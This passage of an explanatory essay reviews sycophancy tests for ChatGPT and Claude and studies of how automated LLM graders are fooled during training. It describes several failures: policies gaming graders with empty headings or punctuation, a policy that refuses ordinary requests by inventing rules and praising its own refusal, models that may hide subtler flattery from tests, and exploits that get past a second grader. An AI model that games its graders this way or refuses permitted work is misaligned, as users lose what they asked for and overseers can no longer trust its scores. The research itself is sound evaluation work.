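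Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that developers who try to teach a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". This is mainly a risk if they use the test score as a reward. If they use it only to decide whether to release a finished model, there is less pressure toward flattery that the test misses, although choosing the best of many candidates has a weaker version of the same effect. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Adler also asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one, since having a test doesn't guarantee that it works.

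Mowshowitz thought OpenAI should stop using thumbs ratings as a reward altogether. OpenAI said instead that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people follow bad advice and later regret it, but it will help less when they never discover that the advice was bad, or when they enjoy the praise for months.

### What later sycophancy tests show

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that the last couple of updates had been too flattering. A company that compares each new version only with the previous one can easily miss such gradual change.

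GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the following results for its main model and for the version that reasons at length before answering.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 main | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed conversations (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Sycophancy in real conversations, compared with GPT-4o | | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users | |

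These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5. If the same scoring method produced the figures in the table, they show that training reduced the flattery the method detects, but not whether GPT-5 learned subtler flattery that it misses, which was Adler's concern. The figures from real conversations are stronger evidence than those from the fixed test because OpenAI randomly sampled answers to actual users. But OpenAI called them preliminary, and they may miss the same subtler flattery.

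Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, also includes sycophancy in its alignment assessment, and the company says the model scored 70% to 85% lower on its sycophancy measures than Opus 4.1. In Anthropic's tests, one AI model plays the user for dozens of exchanges, another grades the conversation, and people check some of the results. The model has more chances to give in gradually in a longer conversation, but the grader still has to recognise when it does.

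Independent studies of ChatGPT have looked mostly at mental health, which overlaps with sycophancy but is a different subject. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation, found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises significantly better than the earlier model, but still had trouble when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

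Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. By then OpenAI had sycophancy tests, but it still had commercial reasons to please users.

That month, OpenAI also introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations in which users show signs of psychosis or mania. It built them around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so the tests are demanding, but they are based on failures the company had already found.

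OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a more flexible version, in which a simulated user reacts to whatever the model writes, so the conversation can reach situations that nobody scripted. GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well as the previous Instant model. It scored somewhat worse on emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant, and trials with real users showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

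The score in these simulations is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, so a conversation with 49 acceptable replies and one dangerous reply would score 98%. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), a review of the system card for the related GPT-5.5 model, Mowshowitz sees no improvement on the mental health measures and criticizes them for testing only whether the model broke a policy. A reply that called a soggy cereal cafe a promising idea would probably not count as a violation.

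## Automated graders that agreed with people and were then fooled

Anthropic's sycophancy tests use one AI model to grade another's conversations, and many developers also use such graders during training. A grader can mark thousands of answers in the time a person takes to read a few. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that graders often agree with people more than 80% of the time. Developers rely heavily on that agreement when they choose a grader, much as OpenAI chose raters who agreed with its researchers.

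Zhao and colleagues studied graders that are given the correct answer, which makes their task easier than that of most graders. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and judges whether the response matches the reference. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". Developers use a model for this because a simple program can fail to recognise the same answer when it is written differently.

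### A training run that ended in empty answers

Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the grader. During training, the small model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (about 20 words), and its behaviour moved sharply away from that of the starting model.

The researchers traced the fault by giving the trained model 5,000 new questions and reading its responses. About 94% were the same two-word heading for a reasoning section, with nothing after it. Nearly all the rest were a single sentence saying that the model would solve the problem step by step. The grader marked about 90% of these responses correct.

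A person with the reference answer would almost never accept a bare heading as a match, so this exploit differs from the robot hand, which fooled the people watching it. But the grader had replaced the raters, so nobody was there to reject the headings.

### High agreement scores

Zhao and colleagues then tested other graders on ten empty responses, including headings, translations of a heading, punctuation marks and a blank space. They paired each response with about 18,000 questions from five datasets. They also measured how well most of the graders agreed with the majority view of five of the researchers on 500 ordinary answers.

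| Grader | Agreement with people (kappa) | Average false approval rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Omni-Judge | 0.81 | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted more than four times as many empty responses. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people less than the 72B model did, but was much harder to fool. Two other leading models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, were correct about 95% of the time on a public test of graders. Yet o1 accepted 6% of the empty responses on average and 37% in the worst case, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 12% on average and 58% in the worst case.

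The agreement test couldn't reveal the weakness because its 500 answers came from a model that was trying to solve the problems. Adding a few empty responses would barely have changed the score. If half of the 500 answers are right and a grader agrees with people on 470 of them, kappa is 0.88. Adding five empty responses that the grader accepts two-thirds of the time lowers kappa only to 0.87.

The general-purpose graders also had a written rule that covered the fault, which was to answer "no" if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

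### Why the largest graders did badly

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large graders sometimes solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the policy's response. They noticed Claude Sonnet 4 doing this occasionally. If they are right, a grader that is good at mathematics would often find a match even when the response is blank.

They tested the idea by removing the question, so the grader saw only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average false approval rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on harder mathematics. On open-ended questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, so solving the problem can't be the whole explanation. Many open-ended answers also can't be judged without the question.

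Asking the same grader several times was much less dependable. Zhao and colleagues had graders reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate fell from 67% to 51%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13% to 40%. They introduced the reasoning and the voting together, so the results can't separate their effects.

### Retraining the grader

The researchers repaired the fault by adding examples of it to a grader's training data:

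1. They start with 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train a grader.
2. They pick 20,000 of the questions and have GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each.
3. They keep only the first sentence, which usually restates the task and contains no answer.
4. They label all 20,000 sentences "no" and train a new grader on the combined set.

None of the ten test responses appeared among the new examples. The fairest comparison is with the other team's grader, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and was trained on the same 160,000 answers.

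| | Agreement with people (kappa) | Average false approval rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with no grader training | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the 160,000 graded answers | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on these and the 20,000 new examples | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary grader training. On four of the five datasets, the other team's grader already accepted at most 0.1% of the empty responses on average, so the repair could improve little there. It helped on the open-ended questions, where the average acceptance rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. That gain is still worthwhile because a policy in training can use an exploit that works on only one kind of question.

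Qwen2.5-72B, the grader that had been fooled in the original run, labelled the 160,000 answers. These were genuine attempts at the questions, which it graded fairly reliably. That probably explains why a grader trained on its labels didn't pick up its tendency to accept empty answers.

The repair doesn't seem to have made the grader reject many more good answers. The repaired grader was slightly less accurate than the comparison grader on one public test (94.5% against 95.0%) and slightly more accurate on a harder one (84.4% against 82.5%).

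### Whether the repair covers new faults

The repaired grader was trained on full sentences and then rejected punctuation marks, blank spaces and headings in other languages, so it had learned more than a list of phrases. But all ten test responses, like the training examples, contain no answer, so they can't show how the grader would treat a false claim that an answer has already been verified, or an instruction addressed to the grader.

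Zhao and colleagues also devised a way to find more exploits automatically. They searched about 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar in meaning to the known headings. They tried six of these on GPT-4o, which accepted them 5% to 26% of the time, depending on the dataset. They report these results only for GPT-4o. Because the search looks for phrases similar to known exploits, it would be unlikely to find an unrelated one.

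The tests don't establish the researchers' claim that their graders can be safely used in training, because no policy was trained against the repaired graders to expose their weaknesses. A stronger test would repeat the original training run with a repaired grader and have people read the results.

Lyu and colleagues show why such a run matters. They listed 14 kinds of worthless answer, and in each of four training runs they made the grader automatically reject one kind, to imitate a perfect repair of a single fault. All four runs still ended in exploitation. In two of them, they blocked the kind that had spread first in the original run, but another kind took its place. The block delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300.

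Retraining could work better than a rule that blocks one kind of answer, because it can teach a grader to reject related answers too. The 14 kinds include false claims of correctness and instructions to the grader, so they would be a useful test of Zhao's repair. However, the seven graders that Lyu and colleagues examined did not include the repaired ones.

They also tested newer models, including two released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 kinds more than 1.5% of the time. Qwen3.6-35B almost always rejected the kind of heading that ruined Zhao's run, but accepted a single punctuation mark on 85% of problems. Its average acceptance rate over the 14 kinds is only about 6%, which would look acceptable in a summary of test results.

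### Exploits that fool a second grader

A developer can also have a stronger grader mark some of the policy's work during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, using a grader from a different model family. If the training grader's scores keep rising while the stronger grader's don't, the policy is probably exploiting the training grader. One grader can be consistently stricter than the other, since only a widening gap is a warning sign. But the gap may not widen if the same exploit works on both graders, and *Rubric Dropout* describes its stronger grader as "not ground truth".

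Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an exploit of this kind in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small graders to match the scores of a larger reference model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works for numerical scores. The small graders did well, but their agreement was with another model rather than with people.

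Some of the graders gave a score immediately, and the largest of these reached an alpha of 0.88. Policies trained against them eventually earned nearly perfect scores in training, while the scores the reference model gave the same answers fell. Scoring the answers with a second grader as well would have caught this.

Other graders reasoned before giving a score. One of them had a slightly lower alpha of 0.86, but a policy trained against it earned high scores from the reference model too. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of this policy's answers and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused the request, invented a rule that prohibited it, and added an assessment praising the refusal. For example, when a user asked for 350 words on the habits of successful people, the policy claimed that the platform didn't allow essays.

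The reference model's instructions already contained warnings about manipulative answers, because the researchers had seen some in earlier trials. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, without success. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which grades a public benchmark by comparing pairs of answers. The policy, a small Llama model, scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing tasks, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

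An agreement score of 0.86 or 0.88 gave no indication of any of this. The researchers found the trick by reading the answers, and a user who had asked for an essay would have noticed it immediately.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training graders with a panel of three leading models from different families, and found that stronger training graders substantially reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. These graders worked from a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. When the rubric left out important faults, strong graders that used it preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the original.

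Another approach is to search the policy's outputs for signs of exploitation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in graders to study how policies exploit them, and introduces an automatic detector. Like planted bugs, planted biases have the drawback that somebody has to think of them first.

### Where model labels differ from people's

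Graders make systematic mistakes even when no policy is being optimized against them. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven models with crowd raters who had labelled news comments as toxic or not. Two models labelled all 1.25 million comments, and the other five labelled a 5% sample. All seven tended to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity.

Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Anthropic's Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with at least four such words. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%. The crowd might have missed some subtle rudeness, but the pattern was just as strong in comments that no rater had objected to.

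Yue and Vance also changed "you" to "they" in harmless replies deep in discussions, and the share Haiku flagged fell from 28% to 20%, so the word "you" caused some of the errors, but not all.

The mistake is large enough to reverse a research finding. People say "you" more often in replies deep in a discussion, so Haiku's labels make discussions appear to grow more toxic as they continue, while the crowd's labels show a slight decline. In one comparison, Haiku's labels agreed with the crowd's more closely than those of Google's Gemma did (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26), but only Gemma's showed the trend in the right direction.

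If a developer used such a labeller to reward politeness, the policy might learn from the labeller's mistake to avoid addressing the user directly, though nobody has tested this.

Raw agreement can make a model look more accurate than it is, just as it can with human raters. In *COMPORCA*, Glass and Miron (2026) had one model judge each of 4.2 million chatbot responses five times to find those that didn't deliver what the user had asked for. Where all five verdicts matched, they agreed with human labels an estimated 97.2% of the time. But almost every response did fulfil the request, so a rater who never reported a failure would have agreed with the human labels about 96% of the time.

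Kappa was 0.84 on the human-labelled sample, which contained many failures, but fell to 0.44 when Glass and Miron reweighted the sample to match the full collection. People found four failures among 150 responses that the model had cleared all five times. Scaled up, this would mean the model missed about 70% of all failures, although four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. Glass and Miron point out that repeated grading can identify items where a model's verdicts vary but can't correct a mistake it makes every time.

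Graders may also be biased towards their own writing. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers, and those of models from the same family, higher than other models' answers that people judged to be of similar quality. Both models are now old, and other models in the study showed little or no bias, so a developer would have to test each new grader for it.

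### Graders and human raters compared

Automated graders are much easier to test than people. Each grader in Zhao's main experiment made about 180,000 judgments. A person taking five seconds per judgment would need about 250 hours, and would recognise the ten responses long before the end. A developer can also repeat the test after every update. If a grader accepts none of 5,000 examples of an exploit, its false approval rate for that exploit on similar questions is very probably below 0.06%. After repairing a grader, the developer can have it mark all the old answers again, which would be expensive with people.

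If one grader does all the rating, its blind spot affects every judgment. Suppose one of 40 human raters accepts empty answers and the others reject them. A policy that gives only empty answers would have 2.5% of them approved, which is too few for the habit to spread unless nearly all the other answers it could give also fail. A single automated grader with the same weakness could approve every empty answer.

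The experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that people share blind spots too, though Kohli's estimates suggest that they share fewer than models do. Using graders from several developers would help with faults that only some graders accept, but it wouldn't have helped with the word "you", since the seven models came from six developers.

A person who sees the same two-word heading 50 times in a morning will also probably notice and report it, whereas an automated grader usually judges each answer separately. Simple statistics can give a similar warning, as falling response length did in Zhao's run, but they would be less useful against an exploit that produced long and varied answers.

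Yue and Vance propose combining the two kinds of rater. A model labels everything, and people label a random sample that favours the items most likely to change the result. The human labels are then used to correct the model's overall estimate. Because every item has a known chance of selection, the correction works on average even if the model's mistakes follow a pattern nobody has thought of. About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend in discussions. In training, the method would still need fresh labels from people who recognise the faults.
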